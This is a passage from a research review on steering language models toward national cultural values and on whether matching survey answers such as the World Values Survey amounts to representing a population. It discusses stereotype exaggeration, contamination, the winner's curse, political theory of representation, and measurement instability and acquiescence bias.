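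The comparison sets voters' own positions against their party's position, which is a flaw because a party can be more extreme than its voters. A model that placed such a party correctly would still get a positive $\gamma$. The human respondents faced the same mismatch, so it doesn't explain why the models went further than the respondents did, unless the models represent the parties' platforms more accurately.

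Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, came closer to how people steer models in practice. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of real respondents and asked them questions from the WVS and an American social survey. They then calculated the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but as much as 67 per cent among simulated ones. When the models gave a probability for each option, the overall shares of answers still matched the human ones reasonably well, much as the formula predicts. The larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest, which has 8 billion parameters.

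Part of this effect may instead occur because simulated members of a group give nearly the same answer, which makes group membership account for more of the variation even when the group's average is right. But the exaggeration also appeared when the models gave probabilities for all the options, a format that preserves more of the disagreement within a group.

The results also depend on how the researcher words the question. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well a classifier could tell social groups apart from the answers of GPT-4o mini and Llama. When the models answered for themselves under a persona, the classifier did little better than chance in most domains. When they predicted how a group would answer, the classifier's accuracy exceeded 90 per cent in several domains, far above its accuracy on human answers. A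 prompt such as "answer as a typical Thai person" arguably combines the two tasks.

Defenders can reply that stereotypes are often partly accurate. In the formula, a positive $\gamma$ means the model has the direction of the difference right, which is useful information about the groups. If $\gamma$ were the same for every question, anyone could recover the true gap by dividing the predicted gap by $1 + 2\gamma$. But $\gamma$ varied widely in Jeoung and colleagues' data. For GPT-4, it averaged 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so a correction based on the average would often be badly off. Estimating $\gamma$ separately for each question requires the human answers that the model was supposed to supply.

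Prompts can also reduce the exaggeration. Jeoung and colleagues warned the models about stereotyping and tracked a second measure, which rises when a model ties a party too strongly to its most distinctive position. On the political questions, the warning lowered GPT-4's value from 115 to 27, compared with 18 for the survey, but raised Llama3-8B's from 11 to 17.

### Remembering published results

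Survey results are public, so a model may have seen the answers to a question in pretraining even if that question was held out of fine-tuning. A high score on an old question could therefore come from recall or prediction, and recall won't help with a new question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) likewise argues that when a simulated experiment matches human results because of material in the training data, the match is a poor guide to related cases. Researchers still rarely check for overlap between test material and training data.

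There is little direct evidence of how much models remember. GPT-4.1's recall of the Czech election result shows that models can store published totals. For questionnaires, most of the evidence is about the questions, not the answers people gave. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including one that measures Schwartz's basic values. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item's text. On average, the replies were no closer to the real item than a general description of the trait was (a similarity of 0.31 against 0.32). GPT-5 scored much higher, at 0.56, and filled in a missing keyword correctly in 79 per cent of items.

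Models were also good at producing a requested score. When Han and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer so as to reach a given score on an item, it missed by 0.10 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale. They count this as contamination, but a model that had never seen the questionnaire might do this by reading the item carefully. The result is still awkward for value-steering, because a strong model can produce a desired value profile on demand.

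Other checks are inconclusive. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested whether 37 models could reproduce the published Lithuanian wording of survey items, and 22 of them never reproduced it closely. Those models may still have learned the content from the English version or another translation. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, whose training data runs to October 2023, on an American survey from 2022. The paper considers it unlikely that the training data included the results for each demographic group, but it can't rule out summaries of the survey because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data.

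Researchers can avoid the problem by making their predictions before the answers exist. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) does this for 22 questions in a survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. For each of the 1,271 people who had taken the survey in 2025, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the person's profile and answers to 258 questions, and had it answer as that person. They registered the predictions in July 2026, before the new survey began.

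The predicted ranking of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the ranking from 1,161 real respondents. Two statistical predictions based on the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19. Ten of the questions had already appeared in the 2024 survey, but leaving them out raised the correlation to 0.80. Recall of the results cannot explain this correlation, which is among the best evidence that a model can extend what it knows about a population to new questions.

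This is not evidence that the simulated residents resemble the real ones in detail, because the predicted distribution of answers differed significantly from the human one on 20 of the 22 questions. GPT-4.1 predicted that 85 per cent of residents would walk a few times a week, but only 16 per cent reported doing so. In a separate question, it predicted that 4 per cent would know nothing about a local neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56 per cent. The detailed prompts also matter, because a model given 258 of a person's answers has to infer much less than one given only the name of a country.

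In the study by Bafna and colleagues, the model correctly predicted the direction of the difference between Black and White residents on 86 per cent of questions, although the researchers had expected stereotypes to distort the predicted differences between racial groups. It failed to predict which of these differences would be large (a correlation of −0.05). This fits the kernel-of-truth account, in which a model correctly predicts which way groups differ but not by how much. The model got the direction of differences between liberals and conservatives right only 52 per cent of the time, but the two groups barely differed on these mostly local questions, so there was little to predict.

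Other tests on new material give mixed results. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) asked models, in Mandarin, to predict individuals' answers to survey questions the models had not seen. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for always choosing the most common answer and 58 per cent for a statistical model trained on the same population. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted how experimental treatments would change people's survey answers. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.91 overall and 0.94 for unpublished studies, so the accuracy did not come from recalling published results. The paper also describes a study in which models were poor at predicting what people would pay for unfamiliar products, such as toothpaste in unusual flavours, even after training on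 answers about ordinary products.

### Choosing the setting that scores best

Steering involves many choices, including the wording of the prompt, the layer at which to add a vector and the vector's strength $\alpha$. Developers often make these choices by trying several options on the benchmark and keeping the one with the best score. That score is then too high on average, even if everyone acts in good faith.

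Suppose a developer tries ten prompts that are equally good, each with a true score of 0.80. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so each measured score is off by some amount of luck, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.02. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of $K$ measured scores will on average be

$$E[\text{best score}] = q + c_K\,\sigma$$

where $q$ is the true score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $c_K$ is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The developer will therefore report about 0.83, and a search through a hundred prompts would bring the figure to 0.85 without any improvement in the model.

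Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on 14 benchmarks for tasks such as programming and customer service. The top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On a programming benchmark with 500 tasks, they estimated the excess at 0.9 points, more than the 0.8 points by which the typical new record in 2025 beat the old one. Keeping the questions secret doesn't reduce the bias, because it comes from luck and not from leaked answers, but quadrupling the number of questions halves it. Value benchmarks often have far fewer than 500 questions, and the cultural map uses only ten.

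The standard remedy is to choose the setting on one set of items and report its score on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, refine this for prompt searches. They fix a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly split a fresh pool of questions in two. In each split, one part determines how much weight each prompt gets and the other supplies the score. On a test of general knowledge, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether the tuned prompt beat the default.

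Dang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on one batch of dilemmas and reported results on another, so they didn't fit $\alpha$ to the dilemmas behind the reported results. But they derived all the dilemmas from the same ten map items, so the second batch can't show whether the steering also works for values that the map leaves out.

A search can also exploit the quirks of a questionnaire, and new questions from the same questionnaire won't reveal this. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) used a program to search for a soft prompt, a string of numbers used in place of written instructions, that would bring models closer to a country's answers on Hofstede's questionnaire. The error on that questionnaire fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country, but such gains did not always carry over to outside measures, which included the WVS. A second questionnaire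 is therefore a stronger test than new questions from the first.

Researchers also choose the format of the test. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined an earlier study that had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and ten in Nigeria. The study's main findings did not hold up once models could also answer that they were indifferent. New questions in the same format would not have fixed this problem. Registering the format in advance at least stops researchers from picking the one that gives the best result. Bafna and colleagues registered their model, prompt and analysis in this way.

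## The view that likeness to a survey is not representation

Defenders and critics of benchmark gains both treat representation as resemblance, and disagree about how close the resemblance is. Some philosophers and social scientists would say that even complete resemblance leaves open whether a model represents a population. If a version of GPT-4o, told to answer as a Jordanian, reproduced Jordan's survey results perfectly, including which opinions go together and how they differ by age, region and religion, Jordanians would still not have chosen it, could not correct it, and might never have heard of it. Whether it represented them would depend on what "represent" means.

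### Senses of "representative"

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word "representative" through a century of use and find several meanings that people often confuse. A thing may be representative because it is typical, like a town that resembles most other towns. A sample may be representative because it is proportionate, so that a group with 2 per cent of the population also has 2 per cent of the sample. It may cover the population, with enough members of every relevant group to support conclusions about each. Or it may be inclusive, meaning that it leaves out nobody who ought to have a voice.

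These meanings can conflict. A proportionate sample of 1,000 people includes only 20 from the 2 per cent group, too few for reliable conclusions about it. A researcher who wants coverage has to interview more people from that group, and the raw sample is then no longer proportionate.

The statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling in 1895, wanted an "approximate miniature" of the whole population. Chasalow and Levy point out that a miniature correct in every respect is impossible. Nobody can check every characteristic, let alone every combination of them, so someone has to decide which characteristics matter. Even a GPT-4o that matched a survey perfectly would therefore be a perfect likeness only on the questions that someone had thought to ask.

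### Standing for people and acting for them

Political theorists use the word in further ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* starts from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which separates four views:

- On the descriptive view, representatives resemble the people they represent.
- On the symbolic view, the people accept them as standing for the group.
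- On the substantive view, they act in the people's interest.
- On the formalistic view, they hold their position through authorization, the process that gives them power to act for others, and accountability, the people's means of making them answer for what they do.

Thomas Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019), notes that German has separate verbs for two senses of the English "represent". It uses *vertreten* for acting on someone's behalf, as a lawyer or a member of parliament does, and *darstellen* for depicting something, as a picture does. A steered model that scores well against a survey at best depicts the population accurately.

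Pitkin objected that the descriptive view leaves "no room for representation as accountability". A legislator may share the age, religion and income of her constituents and still vote against them, and the likeness gives them no way to stop her.

Chasalow and Levy describe a change in American crop reporting after which, in the words of a historian they quote, "representativity had replaced participation". From the 1860s, farmers chose neighbours of good judgement to report on local crops, and the Department of Agriculture soon took over the method. These reporters were chosen because they were not typical farmers. When their estimates proved unreliable in the 1920s, the department began asking farmers about their own farms only, and eventually selected the farmers at random. Random sampling made the respondents more like farmers in general, but it ended the department's long relationship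 with its volunteers.

The senses can all be applied to GPT-4o under the prompt that brought it within 0.36 map units of Jordan.

| Sense | What it would mean for the model | Could a benchmark test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | It answers like an average Jordanian | Yes. The map distance does this for ten items |
| Proportionate | Its answers divide as Jordanians' answers do | Yes, but not from one fixed answer per question |
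| Covering | It answers accurately for small groups as well as large ones | Yes, for groups that a survey has sampled in sufficient numbers |
| Inclusive | All kinds of Jordanians had a say in how developers built and tested it | No. This takes a record of who took part |
| Acting in their interest | Decisions that rely on it serve Jordanians | Partly. Researchers can measure outcomes, but people disagree about what their interests are |
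| Authorized | Jordanians agreed to its use in their name | No |
| Accountable | Jordanians can demand reasons, correct it or end its use | No |

Symbolic acceptance is not in the table because researchers can test it only by asking Jordanians, as researchers have begun to do with other populations in some studies. Authorization and accountability are not properties of the model's answers, so a longer questionnaire or a better distance measure would not help to assess them.

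### Representative of what, of whom and of when

Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, argue that a claim to be representative means little unless it specifies what, whom and what time is being represented. One of their examples, a detector of hate speech in Portuguese, shows that the right sample depends on what the detector is for. A random sample of online posts would come mostly from Brazil, and a detector could do well on it but fail in Portugal, where *bicha*, a slur in Brazil, means a queue. If hateful expressions were ten times as varied in Portugal as in Brazil, the test might need ten times as many examples from Portugal, even though Brazil has far more people.

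In GPT-4o's match with Jordan, the "what" is ten survey items, the "whom" is the Jordanians who agreed to an interview, and the "when" is an average over survey years. The match has no specified purpose because GPT-4o is a general chatbot. Bergman and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to design anything close to a representative test for a model with no defined use.

They also describe a ladder of representation that rises from exclusion, through tokenism and inclusion, to a community's control over the system. Appearing as data in a test is the "bare-minimum". More data about a group does not always move it up the ladder. African Americans, for example, are over-represented in American predictive policing systems but have little power over their design.

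### Who writes the questions

Comparing a model with a survey also assumes that the survey represents the population. In 1929 Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, that many readers took for a portrait of America. Chasalow and Levy recount that the Lynds wanted a town "as representative as possible" of American life, but deliberately chose one with few Black and foreign-born residents. The Lynds asked schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth, and left Black children's answers out of the table.

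Modern surveys draw much better samples, but their designers still choose the questions, and that choice can hide differences between people. In *The Citizen as Respondent*, the political scientist Verba (1996) discusses research which found that American voters and non-voters gave similar answers to policy questions written by the surveyors. Verba and colleagues found much larger differences when they compared politically active and inactive people on their economic circumstances, their need for government help and the issues that moved them to act. A model could match every answer to the surveyors' questions and still miss what the inactive people most needed.

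The cultural map shows how Jordan differs from other countries, which may not be what matters most to Jordanians. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) focuses on the map's items when comparing models with populations because those items distinguish countries well. Questions about family and friends do not, since people nearly everywhere call them important.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of 225 items in English and Russian that uses the same two axes, notes that the survey tradition's own index is non-invariant across cultural zones, so the same score can reflect different attitudes in different places. For example, people may refuse to sign petitions because they have little interest in politics or because signing is dangerous where they live. *GYROval* also calls the axes a contestable way of ordering societies and warns that its scores describe a model's answers to its items, not any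 population.

Non-invariance undermines the claim that steering made a model "more self-expressive" in a sense that holds worldwide. It matters less when a researcher compares a model's answers with Jordanians' answers to the same question, because that comparison doesn't assume the question means the same thing in Jordan and Sweden.

Johnson defends the World Values Survey as the best available baseline. Its waves have covered countries with over 90 per cent of the world's people, mostly through face-to-face interviews under academic supervision. Czolgowski and Iyasele also call it particularly suitable for measuring cultural misalignment. But Johnson follows modern measurement theory, in which validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test, not of the test itself. The survey can therefore be good evidence that a model gives Jordanian answers to ten questions but poor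 evidence that it understands Jordan. Eren and colleagues, who searched for prompts that minimise the map distance, accept this limit and call their survey items a proxy for cultural alignment.

### Countries and cultures

Most value-steering targets a country, and the cultural map describes countries better than the people in them. According to Johnson, its two axes explain about 71 per cent of the variation between societies, but 39 per cent among individual respondents. Some of this drop is to be expected, because averaging over a country removes individual quirks.

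*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. Anthropologists generally see culture as something people practise, dispute and change, not as a list of national traits. On that basis, the paper reviews 20 benchmarks, most of them tests of moral judgement, stereotypes, etiquette or cultural facts, and identifies six design choices that oversimplify culture. The counts below come from its summary table, which has 21 entries. The last column applies each criticism to value-steering scored against the World Values Survey.

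| Design choice | Entries affected | Does it apply to scoring against the survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing material from online platforms whose users are mostly Western and urban | 20 | No. Interviewers seek out national samples |
| Letting a few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 | No. Each country has many respondents |
| Reducing moral judgement to survey scales | 7 | Yes |
| Treating a country as a culture | 6 | Yes, in most studies |
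| Treating the majority's answer as the correct one | 6 | Only if the target is a single answer and not the full shares |
| Removing the context from a question | 4 | Yes |

The survey thus avoids the two most common faults, which is a point in its favour. However, the fault counts are rough. For instance, AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise the benchmark LLM-GLOBE in their text for rarely reporting who its annotators were, but do not mark it for that fault in their table. They also chose the benchmarks by hand and do not claim that they are statistically representative of the field.

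AlKhamissi and colleagues object to using countries as units because borders are political creations that cut across languages, religions and migrant communities. SeaExam, one of the benchmarks, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, much as CultureLLM's "Arabic culture" averages Jordan and Iraq. They would keep the national category as one layer among several, and would record disagreements within a group as findings. A developer could partly do this with existing survey data by scoring a model separately for regions, religions and generations. The results would be more detailed, but they would still only measure the model's likeness to a survey.

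### In defence of likeness

Verba gives the best reason not to dismiss surveys in favour of consultation. Governments hear mainly from people who write, donate, campaign and protest, who tend to be better educated and better off. In his data, about 90 per cent of people with advanced education and professional jobs planned meetings and gave presentations, skills that help a person to be heard, compared with around 5 per cent of workers with a high-school education and lower-status jobs. When a congressman tried to abolish federal funding for social science, one of his staff remarked that social scientists "sure know how to write letters", and the funding survived.

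A random survey includes people who would never write such a letter and counts each of them equally. In Verba's phrase, surveys produce "equal representation of all citizens". A developer who replaced survey data with a panel of volunteers from Amman might increase participation but leave most Jordanians unrepresented.

Refusal rates in major American surveys had risen from under 10 per cent to between 25 and 30 per cent, and Verba did not think surveys were a practical route to more equal representation. His argument also supports surveys more than steered models, because people can choose whether to answer a survey but cannot refuse to have a model simulate them.

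For many uses, likeness is also enough. Trying out survey questions on simulated respondents, for instance, requires nobody's authorization. Even in politics, resemblance sometimes has value of its own. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a contingent good. It helps when a group has reason to distrust outsiders, or when its interests are not yet fully articulated and someone with the same experience might recognise them. This defence is harder to extend to a model, which can give the same answers as a group without having had its experiences.

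The most direct reply is that a demand for authorization treats a tool as a delegate. A life table doesn't need authorization from the seventy-year-olds it describes, and a model that estimates opinion seems no different. Mansbridge adds that even human representatives don't always need a formal mandate. Legislators sometimes speak for people outside their districts, who can neither elect nor remove them.

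This reply succeeds as long as people use the model as a tool, but the model's design doesn't determine how they use it. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that an audience can turn someone into an informal representative without any authorization, by treating that person's statements as the group's own or by inviting the person to stand in for the group. Salkin is writing about human beings, but the point also applies to models. If a ministry tests a draft policy on a steered model instead of holding a public hearing, the model has taken the place of a delegate, whatever its developer intended.

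Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe a project that trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could stand in for those individuals in collective decisions. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) observes that research of this kind usually scores models against people's stated preferences, and so judges them as delegates, who should do what their constituents want. It proposes also considering models as trustees, which would act in people's long-term interests even against their present wishes. A trustee model working as intended could therefore score badly on a survey benchmark.

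Even the use of a tool can need justification. In the 1880s, as Chasalow and Levy recount, American life insurers charged Black customers the same price as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit, citing census figures on mortality. Campaigners won laws against this in several Northern states. They argued that death rates from the era of slavery need not hold in the future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the rates. A more accurate life table would have answered only the first argument.

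### Evidence of consent and accountability

The evidence a developer needs depends on what it claims. A score can support a claim of likeness, such as that the model's answer shares are close to Jordan's on 40 new questions. The claim that the model speaks for Jordanians also requires evidence about people and institutions. An auditor would want to know who agreed to the model's use, for which purposes and for how long. Jordanians would also need a way to see and challenge the answers produced in their name.

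Mansbridge notes that accountability can mean explaining one's actions or facing sanctions for them. A language model can generate explanations, but it has no office to lose, so a named organisation would have to bear the consequences of the model's errors. Auditors could check both kinds of accountability using contracts, complaint records and cases in which an objection led to a change.

Consent is the harder requirement, because it is unclear who could give it for a whole country. A government might agree to something that many citizens would reject, and a panel of volunteers has no authority to consent for anyone else. The problem is smaller for a union, a congregation or a town assembly, whose members can vote on the matter and later reverse their decision. Those who make consent a condition of representation should explain to developers how a national population could give it, or accept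 that no model can represent one.

Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions altogether. They hold that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, not only for their results. If voting is one of those parts, a correct prediction of how someone would have voted cannot replace their vote.

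## Is there a stable value in the model to measure?

If a steered model's answers were close to Jordan's under one prompt and close to Greece's under another with the same meaning, its match with Jordan would depend on the prompt as much as on the model. Defenders of benchmark gains therefore need the model's answers to be fairly stable, and critics doubt that they are. People who ask for consent and accountability do not need to settle this question, because even a perfectly stable match would not satisfy them.

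### Three assumptions

Khan and colleagues identify three assumptions behind most survey tests of language models. Stability means the result is a property of the model and stays the same when the test changes in ways that don't affect its meaning. Extrapolability means a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. Steerability means a prompt can reliably make the model take a particular culture's point of view. They tested all three assumptions on five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now about two years old.

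One study tested stability by changing only the format of 180 questions from the WVS and Pew surveys. It listed the answer options in ascending or descending order and asked for either an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often had a larger effect than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114. The actual shifts were probably larger than reported, because the study's effect measure gives only half the difference between two averages when both formats have the same number of answers.

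Another test looked at choices instead of stated values. GPT-4o rewrote 600 job application letters in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models indicated which version they preferred. The researchers varied whether the models compared the letters or rated each alone, whether they had to give reasons, how many points the scale had, and whether they judged as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Of the 24 combinations of a change and a cultural dimension, 13 produced a shift significant at the 1 per cent level. Some of these changes could reasonably affect the judgement, since a career coach may have good reasons to read a letter differently from a hiring manager. People also judge things differently when they see them side by side, so without human results on the same task, the test doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

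To test extrapolation, the researchers had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as citizens of 65 countries. They sorted the countries into clusters using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then repeated the sorting with every smaller set of dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the clusters agreed with those from the full set little better than chance, and the same was true of the human data. This is a good reason not to judge a model's overall likeness to a country from a few issues, but it doesn't show a difference between models and people.

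The steerability test compared the models' answers under a country persona with those of the 15 countries. With a hand-written prompt, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. A prompt that a program optimised on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people in another country represent a country's people better than a steered model does.

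The figure of 6.14 is hard to believe. If countries typically differ by about 0.114 on a question, a model six times as far away would miss by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random answers would miss by only about 0.4. The figure of 1.94 is more plausible, but the comparison still puts the models at a disadvantage. A country's figures summarise a whole national sample, while each model gave one typical answer per question. A single Jordanian's answers would also usually be further from Jordan's average than Lebanon's average is. Khan and colleagues say that the three assumptions fail in general but may hold in particular cases.

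### Noise against signal

Nguyen and Ahmad measured instability separately for each question. They put the ten map items to twelve models, ranging from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each model $m$ and question $q$, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

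Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers across ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, which combine ten descriptions of the respondent ("an average human being", "a typical person") with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The signal, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. On the importance of God, for example, Mistral-7B's answers varied by 2.26 between seeds and 3.74 between prompts, while the models' averages varied by 1.90, so the ratio is (2.26 + 3.74) / 1.90, or 3.16.

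The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 (42 per cent) of the 117 model-question pairs with enough valid answers. Abortion and the index of post-material priorities were the noisiest items. The ratio exceeded 1 on six items for GPT-4o and on only two for GPT-4o-mini, so a larger model was not necessarily steadier. The changes of tone that moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11.

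The ratio has a serious limitation as a test of cultural likeness, because its signal is the spread between models, not between human cultures. If developers steered all twelve models perfectly to Jordan, the models' averages would coincide, the signal would be zero, and any noise would make the ratio infinite. A wide spread between models can also hide instability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 alternative prompts, yet its ratio for that item was only 0.57, because the models' averages were far apart.

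The ratio is therefore better at showing whether a survey can distinguish models than whether it can identify which country a model resembles. For a claim about countries, the noise has to be small compared with the differences between countries, which is the comparison Khan and colleagues used. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the variation within each of eight models with the variation between models and between 5,171 people.

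The ratio also depends on how it combines the two kinds of noise. Independent errors partly cancel, so statisticians normally take the square root of the sum of their squares, which combines errors of 3 and 4 into 5 rather than 7. Nguyen and Ahmad used the plain sum as a cautious upper bound. With the square root, their published values give about 37 pairs (32 per cent) a ratio above 1, and several others a ratio just below 1. For GPT-4o, the sum also counts some noise twice, because the model's answers to the 30 prompts varied at random too.

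A ratio above 1 also describes a single answer. If the errors are independent, averaging over ten prompts cuts the noise to about a third, which is why Tao and colleagues averaged over ten variants. But averaging ten friendly prompts doesn't remove the effect of friendliness. Mistral's shift of 2.41 units is a difference between such averages, so it is harder for defenders to dismiss than the count of 49.

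Small changes to a question's wording can matter too. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God", partly because AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic, had refused the original question. This became the noisiest item, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the survey's wording, the median fell to 0.95.

### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

A model's answers can be stable without expressing a value. A model that chose 4 on every question would be completely reliable, but its answers would depend only on the scale. Psychologists guard against this with reverse-worded items. A questionnaire on anxiety might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", so that an anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second.

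Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this check to 56 models. They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the middle of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is a bias towards high or low answers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. The trait therefore pushes the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both the same way. On a scale from 1 to 5, without noise, four respondents might answer like this:

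| Respondent | Trait | Bias | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Calm | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Prefers high answers | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Prefers low answers | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

A questionnaire with only the first item could not distinguish the anxious respondent from the one who prefers high answers. The second item separates them because no level of anxiety would lead someone to agree with both. The best explanation for agreeing with both is a preference for one end of the scale.

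Differences between respondents in the trait make the two columns correlate negatively, while differences in bias make them correlate positively. For the five traits, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 among 20,993 people who took a 300-item personality test, and between +0.61 and +0.81 among the 56 language models. Under the statistical model, a correlation of $\rho$ implies that bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic variation. That is 81 to 90 per cent for the language models and 9 to 16 per cent for the people. Five small or mid-sized language models gave the same answer to every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation.

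These percentages describe differences between models. If developers had trained all the models to be equally agreeable, most of the remaining differences could come from bias even though each model had a real trait. The models' estimated traits were mostly near the middle of the scale, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Meyer and colleagues also found that the bias was stable within a model, so it can look like a trait. They compared 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. On those with few or no reverse-worded items, the models' reliability scores were 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists usually consider high, but on balanced ones reliability fell to about zero. The ten proprietary models had about half as much bias as the open ones on average (0.23 against 0.48), but still more than the average person (0.09). Among the open models, size made little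 difference.

No single correction would remove the problem, because some models lean towards high answers and others towards low ones. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models share the human tendency to agree. In English, turning a neutral choice into a yes-or-no question made them answer "no" more often. Four of the five also did so when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. The study provides little direct evidence about values, because the texts were legal documents and there was no clear pattern in German or Polish. But it shows that a model can respond to the answer word independently of its meaning.

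### From default models to steered ones

Neither Meyer and colleagues nor Nguyen and Ahmad steered their models toward a country. Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk-taking. The bias was larger for risk-taking (0.51) than for personality (0.30), so its size for values is uncertain.

Part of the problem may disappear when a researcher compares a model before and after steering. If the trait moves from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ and the bias stays the same, the change in an ordinary item is

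$$(\theta_1 + b) - (\theta_0 + b) = \theta_1 - \theta_0$$

and the bias cancels. The distance from Jordan's average still contains it, because that distance depends on the model's actual answer and not only on how far the answer moved. A steered model can therefore have moved in the right direction for the right reason and still match Jordan partly by accident.

Steering can also change the bias itself. In CultureLLM's Arabic training data, for instance, the target answer to the statement that men make better political leaders than women is "Strongly agree". A model that had only learned to agree more often would score better on this statement and on every other statement that Jordanians and Iraqis tend to agree with. Asking it whether women make better political leaders than men would show whether it had learned the opinion or only learned to agree.

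The ten map items offer some protection against a bias toward high numbers because their scales run in different directions. A model with this bias would look devout, since 10 means God is very important, but it would also look unhappy, unpatriotic and tolerant of abortion and homosexuality. This combination is less likely to resemble a real country, although the two map coordinates can hide it. None of the items has an exact opposite that would let a researcher separate the bias from the value.

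Studies of steered models mostly test whether a model gives the same answers when questions are repeated, and it often does. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. It reports intraclass correlations, which measure the share of variation that comes from differences between personas rather than between repetitions. These ranged from 0.645 for political interest to 0.947 for personal responsibility for the climate, with religiosity at 0.930. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), which examines how personas and language affect cultural values, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.997 over 30 repetitions.

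Repeating an identical prompt is an easy test, and real people don't answer with near-perfect consistency. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a better standard, comparing simulated respondents with real ones, most of whom answered again ten days later. Some of those people had changed their minds, so their consistency understates the reliability of the questions. The paper also tests the simulated respondents with reworded questions.

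Rewording the persona changes the scores more than repeating the same prompt does. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models answered a questionnaire about attention deficit disorder as people with low, moderate or high symptoms. Scores for the three levels remained clearly distinct under every description, but the moderate persona averaged 15.1 when the prompt gave its position on a scale and 21.1 when the prompt described the person in text. If values behave similarly, steering will reliably distinguish a very religious population from a secular one, but where a population in between falls will depend on how the developer describes it.

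### Questions that are easy to recognise

A model can also give consistent answers because it recognises what a questionnaire is testing. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking eight open models whether a given item measured a given value or personality trait. On established questionnaires, the models' average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false matches and is 1 for perfect recognition, was between 0.69 and 0.83. It was only 0.09 on realistic user requests with possible replies, which earlier research had linked to the same values and traits through human ratings.

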